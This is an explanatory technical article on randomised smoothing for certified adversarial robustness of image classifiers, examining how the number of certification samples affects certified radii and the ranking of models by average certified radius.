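# How the number of certification samples affects certified robustness rankings in randomised smoothing

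## What is the sample budget in randomised smoothing?

Randomised smoothing is a method for proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a classifier's prediction. An evaluator adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy, and uses the tally of answers to calculate a distance within which the prediction is guaranteed to stay the same. The sample budget, N, is the number of noisy copies. A larger budget takes more computing time and usually yields a larger guaranteed distance, because the evaluator can estimate the classifier's behaviour under noise more precisely.

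Randomised smoothing defends neural networks against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image, too small for the human eye to notice, that make a network return a wrong label. An adversary can usually find one for an image that the network labels correctly. Many defences hold only until somebody designs a stronger attack. A certified defence comes with a proof, or certificate, that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, whatever the attack. In *Position*, a critique of how the field presents these proofs, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) caution that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, so a wrong prediction can have a certificate too.

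### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

Any ordinary classifier can serve as the base classifier. To make a noisy copy of an image, the evaluator adds independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier gives most often on such copies. The top-class probability, p_A, is the true probability that the base classifier gives that class on a noisy copy.

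Earlier work had proved looser guarantees for this construction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tight one. If p_A is above 1/2, no perturbation shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

changes the smoothed classifier's prediction. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the value below which 90 per cent of standard normal draws fall. The length of a perturbation is its Euclidean (ℓ2) length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. To give a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

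When the adversary shifts the input by a perturbation δ, all its noisy copies shift with it, and the top class may lose votes. How many it loses depends on the base classifier. The evaluator knows only p_A about that classifier, so the guarantee must hold for the worst classifier with that p_A. This worst classifier can be found by an argument close to the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. It is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ, so the shift moves the noisy copies directly towards the boundary. For this classifier, the top class has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) after the shift, which is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the distance from the original input to the boundary. With p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, this distance is 1.28.

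If the base classifier is linear and there are two classes, the formula gives the true distance to the boundary. For a neural network, the true safe distance may be longer, but nobody can prove that from p_A alone.

### The CERTIFY procedure

The formula needs p_A, and for a neural network there is no practical way to compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling, in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

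1. Draw a small first sample, normally 100 noisy copies, and take the base classifier's most frequent answer as the guess for the top class.
2. Draw a fresh sample of N noisy copies and count the number of votes, k, for the guessed class.
3. From k and N, compute a lower confidence bound, a value that lies below the true probability of the guessed class with probability at least 1 − α. The failure probability α is usually 0.001.
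4. If the bound is above 1/2, return the guessed class with a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two samples have to be separate because the class that came first in one set of draws may lead partly by luck, and reusing those draws would bias the estimate of its probability upwards. The first sample can be small because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, the base classifier tends to put most of its weight on one class. A wrong guess rarely leads to a false certificate. A class that is not the smoothed classifier's choice has a true probability of at most one half, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains.

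The full theorem also has a term for the probability of the runner-up class. CERTIFY avoids estimating it separately by assigning all the remaining probability to that class, which simplifies the radius to the formula above. Cohen and colleagues found that this assumption is usually close to what happens.

Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. The count k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or more votes in N draws equals α. For any smaller p, that chance is below α. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives the same bound as a quantile of a beta distribution, Beta⁻¹(α; k, N − k + 1), which is convenient for calculation.

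*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) shows that this bound is the tightest available without adding extra randomness to the calculation, but that it is still somewhat conservative. Because there are only N + 1 possible counts, the chance of error equals α exactly for only a few values of p_A and is lower for the rest.

### What α promises

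For each input, the chance that CERTIFY returns a class and radius with a false guarantee is at most α, or one in a thousand when α = 0.001. This probability describes the procedure over its random noise draws. After sampling, the bound either lies below p_A or it does not, and Voráček stresses that a confidence interval gives no assurance after the fact about any individual estimate. The limit of α also assumes that the evaluator fixed N beforehand. An evaluator who draws more samples after a disappointing result and tests again has already used up the allowance for error on the first test.

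Because α applies to each input separately, errors can add up over a test set. On 10,000 images with α = 0.001, as many as ten false certificates would be unsurprising. Cohen and colleagues derive a small correction that extends the per-input guarantee to the whole test set. If a model scores 43 per cent on 10,000 images, their formula gives a true score of at least 42.8 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. For a score of 49 per cent on 500 images, the corrected figure is about 48.0 per cent. They left the correction out of their published results because they considered it negligible for small α.

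### One input worked through

If 90 of the 100 noisy copies in the second sample receive the guessed class, the observed share is 0.9. At a failure probability of 0.001, the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.775, because a class with that true probability would receive 90 or more votes out of 100 about once in a thousand tries. With a noise level of σ = 1, the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.775), or about 0.756. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives the same radius for this case. If the evaluator had known that p_A was 0.9, the radius would have been 1.28.

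The gap of roughly 40 per cent is entirely a matter of sampling. It shrinks if the budget grows while the share of votes stays at 90 per cent:

| Sample budget (N) | Votes for the class | Lower confidence bound | Certified radius (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.867 | 1.11 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 0.890 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 0.897 | 1.26 |
| p_A known exactly | – | 0.900 | 1.28 |

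The base classifier, the input and the noise level are the same in every row. With a budget of 100, an input gets a certificate only if its top class receives at least 66 votes. At 65, the lower bound is just below one half, so CERTIFY abstains.

### Scores for a whole test set

Researchers compare models by certified accuracy, which combines the radii of many inputs into a score. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. A certificate for the wrong class does not count. Cohen and colleagues call the version computed from CERTIFY's output "approximate" certified accuracy because there is a small chance of false certificates, but most later work drops the adjective. The curve of certified accuracy against r starts at the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy (less any abstentions) and falls as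 r grows.

Two such curves can cross, which makes it hard to say which model is better. *MACER* (2020), which introduced a training method of the same name, therefore also reports a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). This is the mean certified radius over the test set, with wrong or abstained inputs counting as zero, and it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. In one of the paper's comparisons, on CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes) with σ = 0.25, the MACER model had a certified accuracy of 59 per cent at radius 0.5, against 57 per cent for a model by Salman and colleagues. At radius 0.75 the MACER model had 43 per cent, against 47. Its ACR was higher, at 0.556 against 0.538.

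Margins of this size often decide which method counts as the state of the art. Sun and colleagues, who argue that the field should abandon ACR, surveyed smoothing papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2024. Of the ten that customised their models and claimed state-of-the-art results, eight reported ACR, and seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### The convention of 100,000 samples

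*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), which introduced smoothing as a certified defence under the name PixelDP, used far fewer draws. It reports that about 300 were typically enough to certify a prediction, which took 0.42 seconds. However, PixelDP's guarantee was looser and its certified radii were much smaller.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for the guess, N = 100,000 for the estimate, and α = 0.001, and these values became standard. They calculated that certifying a radius close to 4σ takes about 100,000 samples even if every noisy copy gets the same class, which suggests why N had to be so large. A smaller budget lowers the maximum radius any input can reach. Five years later, Voráček still described 100,000 samples and α = 0.001 as standard practice.

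Certification is slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one image from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. At that rate, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours for one model at one noise level. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate from the same timing that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take more than 1,500 hours on one card, or about two months. Cohen and colleagues instead certified a subsample of 500 ImageNet images, which takes about 15 hours.

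Certifying a radius takes many more samples than predicting a class. With 100 samples per image, Cohen and colleagues got ImageNet predictions from the smoothed classifier in 0.15 seconds each, with 65 per cent accuracy and 12 per cent abstentions. A few samples are enough to identify the leading class when its lead is wide, but certifying a large radius requires a precise estimate of the size of that lead.

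The guarantee is valid for any N, and recent papers have used budgets smaller than the 2019 convention of 100,000. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-certifies a published CIFAR-10 model on the full test set with 10,000 estimation samples per image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) use 1,950 on ImageNet, after 50 for the guess, and consider even that number too high for many deployments. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses 200, after 20 for the guess. The 2019 convention is 500 times this last budget.

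Differences like these might change the order of two models. The certified radius is a lower bound whose looseness depends on N, and there is no obvious reason why this looseness should reduce the radii of models with different top-class probabilities by the same amount. The order would stay the same if a change of budget scaled every model's radii by the same factor.

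## Which inputs need more samples, and why?

Sampling shortens certified radii by different factors, and how much a larger budget helps depends on the input's top-class probability, p_A. Two papers seem to disagree about whether it helps more when p_A is low or high. Sun and colleagues write that "inputs with lower p_A require a larger budget to certify". The scheme in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets the budget separately for each input and tends to give more samples to those with high p_A.

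Both are right, because they have different goals. Sun and colleagues are concerned with getting a certificate at all, whereas Chen and colleagues want a radius close to the one a much larger budget would give. An input with p_A = 0.51 needs tens of thousands of samples before CERTIFY stops abstaining. But its radius would be only 0.025σ even if the evaluator knew p_A exactly, so a small budget loses little radius. An input with p_A = 0.999 can get a certificate from ten samples, but it needs more than 300,000 to bring its radius within 0.05σ of the true value of 3.09σ.

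Many published results depend on another task, certifying a radius chosen in advance. The inputs that need the most samples for this task are those whose p_A is just above the probability required for that radius. The required probability can be anywhere between one half and one.

### Getting any certificate

CERTIFY returns a certificate when the lower confidence bound is above 1/2. The share of votes for the top class varies from run to run around p_A, with a standard deviation of √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N). When N is large, the binomial distribution is close to a normal one, and the Clopper–Pearson bound lies about z_α standard deviations below the observed share. Here z_α is Φ⁻¹(1 − α), or 3.09 for α = 0.001. On a typical run, therefore,

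lower bound ≈ p_A − z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/N).

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) base their analysis in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* on this approximation. They found a small gap between it and the average Clopper–Pearson bound over 100 trials, and the gap shrank quickly once N passed 100.

For p_A near 1/2, the factor √(p_A(1 − p_A)) is almost exactly 1/2. Setting the lower bound equal to 1/2 and solving for N then gives

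N ≈ (z_α/2)² / (p_A − 1/2)².

The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of p_A's distance from 1/2, so halving the distance quadruples the number. The formula gives about 24,000 samples at p_A = 0.51, 950 at 0.55 and 240 at 0.6. At 0.9 it gives 15, while an exact binomial calculation gives 18, because the normal approximation is crude for so few samples.

With these budgets, the typical run only just reaches the threshold, so CERTIFY still abstains about half the time. A 95 per cent chance of a certificate requires about 2.3 times as many samples, or 56,000 at p_A = 0.51.

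The same formula shows that with 100 samples, CERTIFY will more often than not abstain on any input with p_A below about 0.65. This threshold falls to 0.55 with 1,000 samples, 0.515 with 10,000 and 0.505 with 100,000. At the standard budget, therefore, only inputs in a very narrow range of p_A lack a certificate because of too few samples.

If the correct class has a probability of one half or less, no number of samples will help. Sun and colleagues report that after training, the correct class has a probability below one half for 20 to 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the model and the noise level.

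Park and colleagues measured how many inputs lie in a wider zone near the threshold, where a small error in the estimated probability can decide whether an input gets a certificate. When they certified with 10,000 samples, the lower bound fell between 0.5 and 0.75 for about 17 per cent of test inputs on CIFAR-10, 20 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 21 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. They used a lenient failure probability of 0.25, but with 10,000 samples a stricter one would move each bound by little more than 0.01.

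Park and colleagues also describe input-specific budgeting as giving fewer samples to easy inputs and more to ambiguous ones. This suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether a certificate exists. A rule that limits the absolute loss of radius instead gives easy inputs more samples than ambiguous ones.

#### Abstention in prediction

Cohen and colleagues used a related procedure, PREDICT, to classify ImageNet images without certifying a radius. With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, its abstention rate fell from 12 per cent at 100 samples to 4 per cent at 1,000 and 1 per cent at 10,000. The inputs that benefit from more samples are again those where the vote between classes is close.

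Most inputs that need more samples are also ones that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points. Of these, 7 became wrong predictions, which rose from 23 to 30 per cent, and 4 became correct ones, which rose from 65 to 69 per cent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 samples lowers accuracy little in practice.

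These rates do not apply to CERTIFY, because PREDICT compares the top two classes with each other, while CERTIFY compares the top class with 1/2. Suppose the top class has a probability of 0.45 and the runner-up 0.25, with the rest spread over other classes. PREDICT can usually identify the top class after about 200 samples, but CERTIFY should abstain regardless of the sample count, except with probability at most α. CERTIFY may therefore abstain much more often than PREDICT on a dataset with 1,000 classes, where votes can be spread over many classes.

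### Reaching a fixed radius

To count towards certified accuracy at radius r, a correctly classified input needs a lower bound of at least

q = Φ(r/σ).

The threshold q is 1/2 for r = 0, the case just discussed, 0.841 for r = σ, 0.977 for r = 2σ, and 0.99865 for r = 3σ. The number of samples needed depends on how far p_A lies above q.

The Clopper–Pearson bound reaches q when a class with true probability q would have a chance of at most α of receiving k or more votes. A standard result, the Chernoff bound, limits this chance to exp(−N · KL(k/N‖q)), where

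KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. If votes really arrive with probability p, each one is on average evidence against q, and KL(p‖q) is the average strength of that evidence on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when p = q. For nearby values it is roughly (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so it grows with the square of the distance. On a typical run k/N is close to p_A, and setting the Chernoff bound equal to α gives

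N ≈ ln(1/α) / KL(p_A‖Φ(r/σ)).

For α = 0.001 the numerator is 6.9.

Take σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, so that the threshold is Φ(1) = 0.841, and an input with p_A = 0.9. The first term of the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.841) = 0.0607 and the second is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.159) = −0.0462. The sum is 0.0145, and 6.9/0.0145 is about 480 samples. Other inputs at the same radius need very different numbers:

| Top-class probability (p_A) | Samples to certify r = σ |
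|---|---|
| 0.85 | 24,000 |
| 0.90 | 480 |
| 0.95 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 52 |
| 1 | 40 |

The table omits inputs with p_A = 0.84 because they fall below the threshold, so their true guaranteed radius is shorter than r. Even an input on which the base classifier never errs needs 40 samples, because 39 unanimous votes do not quite rule out a true probability of 0.841.

The formula tends to overestimate the number of samples needed because the Chernoff bound is not tight. In the worked case, an exact binomial calculation gives about 350 samples instead of 480. Very close to the threshold, the excess approaches 45 per cent, so the formula gives 35,000 samples for p_A = 0.51 at r = 0, where the normal approximation gave 24,000. The formula is exact for p_A = 1.

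The same expression approximates the average number of draws in a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. Wald's test examines the votes one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It requires knowing both p_A and q in advance, which no evaluator does, and Voráček uses it as an unattainable ideal for judging practical methods.

A fixed budget wastes most of its samples on inputs far from the threshold. Voráček gives the example of an input with a true probability of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. After 1,000 samples, the chance of placing that input on the wrong side of the threshold is already about two in a billion, but the standard budget is 100,000 samples.

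Whether an input is hard in this sense depends on both the input and the radius r. An input with p_A = 0.999 needs only about 40 samples to be certified at r = σ. To be certified at r = 3σ, its lower bound on p_A must exceed 0.99865. If it receives 99,900 votes out of 100,000, that bound is almost exactly 0.99865, so the standard 100,000 samples certify it only about half the time. Sun and colleagues' statement about low p_A is therefore correct for small radii. At large radii, every input that can be certified has a high p_A, and some of these inputs need a very large number of samples.

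### Keeping the lost radius small

The average certified radius depends on the length of every radius, so it also matters how much of the available σΦ⁻¹(p_A) an input loses to sampling. Two steps give the approximate loss. Sampling first lowers the probability by about z_α√(p_A(1 − p_A)/N). The function Φ⁻¹ then turns this shortfall into a loss of radius, and its slope at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Multiplying the two gives

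loss ≈ σ z_α √(p_A(1 − p_A)/N) / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

As p_A approaches 1, the numerator and denominator both shrink, but the denominator shrinks faster, so the loss grows. The evaluator can estimate p_A more precisely because the votes become more predictable. The standard deviation of a single vote falls from 0.5 at p_A = 0.5 to 0.032 at 0.999, a factor of 16. Over the same range, however, the slope of Φ⁻¹ rises from 2.5 to 297, a factor of nearly 120. The loss at 0.999 is therefore about 7.5 times the loss near 0.5.

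Sun and colleagues note the same steep slope. They calculate that, at the standard budget, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 yields the same 0.7σ gain. The slope they describe is why high-p_A inputs benefit from more samples, although their remark about budgets concerns low-p_A inputs.

The loss is proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The table gives the number of samples needed to limit the loss to 0.05σ and to 5 per cent of the available radius, with α = 0.001. The "relative loss" column gives the loss as a fraction of the available radius, in units of z_α/√N.

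| p_A | Available radius | Samples for a loss of 0.05σ | Relative loss (× z_α/√N) | Samples for a loss of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.025σ | 6,000 | 50 | 9,500,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 6,100 | 5.0 | 96,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 7,800 | 1.7 | 11,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 11,000 | 1.3 | 6,800 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 53,000 | 1.6 | 9,800 |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 340,000 | 3.0 | 35,000 |

For a fixed absolute loss, the budget rises steadily with p_A, slowly at first and then steeply. (In the first row a loss of 0.05σ is more than the whole radius, so the entry shows only how precise the estimate is. With 6,000 samples, CERTIFY would normally abstain on this input.)

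The steep rise occurs because the radius of a very safe input depends on how rare votes against the top class are. Near p_A = 1, the density φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) is roughly (1 − p_A)Φ⁻¹(p_A), so the loss is approximately σz_α / (Φ⁻¹(p_A)√(N(1 − p_A))), where N(1 − p_A) is the expected number of votes against the top class. At p_A = 0.999, only one sample in a thousand produces such a vote, so the evaluator has to draw a great many samples to see enough of them.

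Chen and colleagues compare two inputs, one with p_A = 0.51 and one with p_A = 0.99. They measure the loss in radius relative to the radius at a budget of 100,000 samples, rather than the radius for a known p_A. If each input gets 50,000 samples, the second loses up to 0.0075. Limiting the loss to about 0.0042 for both inputs takes 35,000 samples for the first and 65,000 for the second, which is the same total. The loss formula above reproduces these numbers for σ = 0.5. It also shows that, at equal budgets, an extra sample adds about three times as much radius at 0.99 as at 0.51.

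#### Absolute or relative loss

The loss as a fraction of the radius is U-shaped in p_A. It is high near 1/2, where the radius shrinks to zero but the absolute loss does not. It falls to a minimum of about 1.28 near p_A = 0.94 and rises again towards 1, where the absolute loss grows faster than the radius. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they computed the budgets for their two versions of the rule. The budget rises with p_A throughout when the rule limits the absolute loss, but first falls and then rises again close to 1 when it limits the relative loss.

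Seferis and colleagues treat the right-hand part of this curve as flat, putting the relative loss at about 1.64 z_α/√N for every input with p_A of at least 0.8. With α = 0.001, this predicts a loss of 16 per cent at 1,000 samples and 5 per cent at 10,000. The constant 1.64 is a reasonable approximation for p_A between 0.8 and 0.99, where the true values run from about 1.3 to 1.7, but at 0.999 the true value is nearly twice as large. Treating the curve as flat lets them estimate the loss for a whole dataset without knowing the distribution of p_A in detail, but it underestimates the loss for the inputs that gain most from a very large budget.

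The score determines which kind of loss matters. The average certified radius adds up absolute lengths, so a loss of 0.1σ from a long radius counts as much as the same loss from a short one. For this score, high-p_A inputs are the ones that need more samples, and there are usually many of them. Chen and colleagues estimated p_A for an ImageNet model with a million samples per image and found the values concentrated near 1. Seferis and colleagues saw a similar skew in all the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models they examined.

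### Where the normal approximation fails

The loss formula relies on the normal approximation, which is accurate only with a reasonable number of votes on both sides. Voráček describes how the confidence interval's width depends on Np(1 − p), which is roughly the expected number of dissenting votes when p is near 1. When Np(1 − p) is much larger than 1, the width shrinks like √(p(1 − p)ln(1/α)/N). When it is close to 1, the width shrinks like ln(1/α)/N and the normal formula no longer applies. Seferis and colleagues therefore restrict their result to values of p_A away from 1.

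The approximation can be far off for an input with p_A = 0.999 and a budget of 1,000 samples, where the expected number of dissenting votes is one. If exactly one appears, the normal approximation gives a lower bound of 0.9959 and a radius of 2.64σ, while the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.9908, which gives 2.36σ. No input can get a radius above 2.46σ with 1,000 samples, so the normal approximation's 2.64σ is impossible. The loss formula instead underestimates the radius, giving 2.17σ, because it treats Φ⁻¹ as a straight line over an interval where it bends sharply.

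This problem does not affect the budgets in the table above. Even the last row, which needs 340,000 samples for a loss of 0.05σ, has about 340 expected dissenting votes. At the standard budget of 100,000 samples, the formula still works well for p_A = 0.999, with 100 expected dissenting votes, but it is unreliable for p_A = 0.99999, with only one expected.

### The radius ceiling

When there are no dissenting votes at all, the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form. A class with true probability p receives all N votes with probability p^N. The bound is the value of p for which this equals α, which is α^(1/N). The largest radius that N samples can certify is therefore

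σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

Cohen and colleagues derive this radius ceiling for a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere. Such a classifier is robust at any distance, but a finite number of samples cannot establish that. For α = 0.001 the ceiling rises slowly:

| Sample budget (N) | Highest possible lower bound | Radius ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
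| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the largest radius that can be certified. Cohen and colleagues' figure of about 100,000 samples for a radius of 4σ is the right order of magnitude, but the formula gives about 220,000. A radius of 5σ would need about 24 million.

The ceiling limits every input whose p_A is above α^(1/N), not only those with p_A = 1. Voráček points out that the confidence interval contains all values above α^(1/N), whatever the outcome of the sampling. With 100 samples, inputs with p_A = 0.99 and 0.999 have available radii of 2.33σ and 3.09σ, but neither can get more than 1.50σ, so most of the difference between them is lost.

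In published results, the ceiling appears as a sudden drop at the end of the certified accuracy curve. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 29 per cent of images at radius 1.5 and none at radius 2.0, because their sample budget set a ceiling of 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, where the ceiling was 0.95, certified accuracy was 25 per cent at radius 0.75 and zero at 1.0. These zeros result from the sample budget and do not mean that the models are fragile at those distances. For another ImageNet model with σ = 0.5, Chen and colleagues certified no images at radius 2.0 with a fixed 144,400 samples per image, but 29.8 per cent when one of their adaptive settings allowed up to 500,000.

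Voráček reduces the drop by randomising the bound. When all N votes agree, the randomised bound is the value of p that solves w·p^N = α instead of p^N = α, where w is a random number between 0 and 1. It is never lower than the ordinary bound and has the same failure probability. The gain is usually modest, and with w = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the ceiling rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ.

The ceiling is proportional to σ, so lifting it by raising the noise level takes much less computation than drawing more samples. An evaluator can certify a radius of 2.46 from 1,000 unanimous votes at σ = 1, but would need about 16 million at σ = 0.5. However, the base classifier makes more mistakes on noisier images. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy from 57 to 44 per cent.

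## Can a larger budget reverse the order of two models by average certified radius?

Yes, a larger budget can reverse the order, and for one pair of simple classifiers it does so twice. Sun and colleagues use this pair in their case against the average certified radius (ACR). The test set has two classes of equal size, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier predicts the same class for every input, so it is right on half of them, with p_A = 1, and wrong on the other half. The other classifier predicts the correct class with probability 0.9 on every input. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 samples, but the 0.9 classifier has the higher ACR at 100. The constant classifier leads again at 200 samples and at every larger budget.

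### Why the order changes twice

The constant classifier always gets a unanimous vote, so each input it classifies correctly receives the radius ceiling. Its ACR is half of that, ½Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). With α = 0.001 and N = 50, α^(1/N) is 0.871, so the radius is 1.131 and the ACR is 0.565.

The 0.9 classifier classifies every input correctly, so its ACR is the radius of a typical input. Sun and colleagues assume that exactly 90 per cent of the votes go to the correct class. With 45 votes out of 50, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.707 and the radius is 0.544. The same two calculations give the rest of the table.

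| Sample budget (N) | Constant classifier: radius when correct | Constant classifier: ACR | 0.9 classifier: ACR | Ratio of the two radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.131 | 0.565 | 0.544 | 2.08 |
| 100 | 1.500 | 0.750 | 0.756 | 1.98 |
| 200 | 1.826 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.46 | 1.23 | 1.11 | 2.21 |
| 100,000 | 3.81 | 1.91 | 1.26 | 3.01 |

Because the constant classifier is right only half the time, it has the higher average certified radius whenever its radius is more than twice the other's. It leads at 50 samples, where the 0.9 classifier's five dissenting votes reduce the lower bound from 0.871 to 0.707 and cut the radius by more than half. Doubling the budget to 100 increases the 0.9 classifier's radius by 39 per cent and the constant classifier's by 33 per cent, which is just enough to put the 0.9 classifier ahead.

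The 0.9 classifier's radius cannot exceed 1.28, the radius it would have if its p_A of 0.9 were known exactly, while the ceiling keeps rising with more samples. From about 1,330 samples onwards, the constant classifier's ACR is above 1.28, so no further reversal is possible.

The certified accuracy curves show the same thing. Each classifier's ACR is the area under its curve, which is a rectangle in both cases. The 0.9 classifier's rectangle has a height of 1 and a width of at most 1.28. The constant classifier's rectangle is half as high, but its width grows without limit as the budget increases.

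### How much depends on the details

In a real run the number of votes is random. Averaging the 0.9 classifier's radius over all possible counts raises its ACR slightly, to about 0.560 at 50 samples and 0.915 at 200, because a lucky count adds more radius than an equally unlucky one removes. Both reversals still occur, but the constant classifier's lead at 50 samples shrinks from 0.021 to 0.005, and the second reversal moves to between 200 and 250 samples. Near these crossing points, an evaluator could easily see either order, because on a test set of 500 inputs the 0.9 classifier's ACR would vary by about 0.004 from one run to the next by chance alone.

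The double reversal also requires that the classes be almost exactly balanced or that the constant classifier predict the smaller class. If the class it predicts makes up 52 per cent of the test set, the constant classifier leads at every budget. If that class makes up 40 per cent, the 0.9 classifier leads from 50 samples to about 5,000 and then falls behind.

A single reversal is much easier to produce and does not need a constant classifier. Suppose a model has p_A = 0.999 on 45 per cent of inputs and misclassifies the rest. At 100 samples its ACR is 0.67, compared with 0.77 for the 0.9 classifier. It still trails at 1,000 samples, by 1.07 to 1.11, but leads at 10,000, by 1.27 to 1.23.

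This matters because a published approximation rules out such reversals. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply the flat relative loss of 1.64z_α/√N to a model's whole ACR. They assume that nearly all inputs have a p_A above some threshold of at least 0.7. Their earlier work needed 0.8 and a uniform distribution above it. The loss depends only on α and N, so if the formula were exact, changing the budget would multiply every model's ACR by the same number and leave their order unchanged.

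The constant classifier breaks the assumptions of this result, which exclude probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. In a footnote, Seferis and colleagues call those values pathological and say that they never occur in practice, since the classifier would have to be constant everywhere. The model with p_A = 0.999 is a better test, because the inputs where its certified radius is above zero satisfy the assumption. Seferis and colleagues define z_α as Φ⁻¹(1 − α/2), which is 3.29 for α = 0.001 instead of the 3.09 used above. At 1,000 samples, their formula predicts a loss of 17 per cent for both models, but the 0.9 classifier loses about 13 per cent and the more confident model about 23 per cent. The formula is a good guide to how far ACR falls, but it cannot determine which of two models with similar scores ranks higher.

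At the standard budget of 100,000 samples, the differences are much smaller. Sampling removes about 1.3 per cent of the radius at p_A = 0.9 and 2.9 per cent at 0.999. If two models have nearly all their useful inputs in this range, drawing more samples could overturn a lead of one or two per cent but is unlikely to overturn a larger one. Some published leads are that small. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, *MACER* reports an ACR of 0.792 for its own model and 0.787 for the model by Salman and colleagues, a difference of 0.6 per cent. Inputs with p_A closer to 1 than 0.999 lose more of their radius, so a model with many of them can gain more from extra samples.

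### A constant classifier can reach any ACR

Sun and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any target M and any failure probability α, there is a budget at which a classifier that always gives the same answer has an ACR above M.

The proof is short. With K classes, the most common class must contain at least 1/K of the test inputs. A classifier that always answers with this class gets a unanimous vote on all of them, so each receives the radius ceiling. The other inputs contribute zero. Therefore

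ACR ≥ (σ/K)Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and Φ⁻¹ of it grows without limit, so the right-hand side eventually passes M. Solving for the budget gives

N > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

The published proof has this fraction upside down. With α = 0.001, the printed formula gives N = 2 for every target, but CERTIFY always abstains with two samples. The error does not affect the theorem, which requires only that a sufficiently large N exists.

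The ACR grows extremely slowly with the number of samples. With two classes and σ = 1, an ACR above 1 takes about 300 samples, an ACR above 2 about 220,000, and an ACR above 3 about 7 billion. With ten classes, even an ACR of 1 would take around 9 × 10²³ samples.

A constant classifier would not top the usual image benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so at the standard budget of 100,000 samples a constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38σ, or 0.38 at σ = 1. At σ = 1, Sun and colleagues measured 0.534 for Gaussian training, the basic method of training a network on noisy images, and 0.844 for their best model. The constant classifier would need about 150 million samples per image to reach 0.534. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a constant classifier's ACR would be about 0.004σ at the standard budget.

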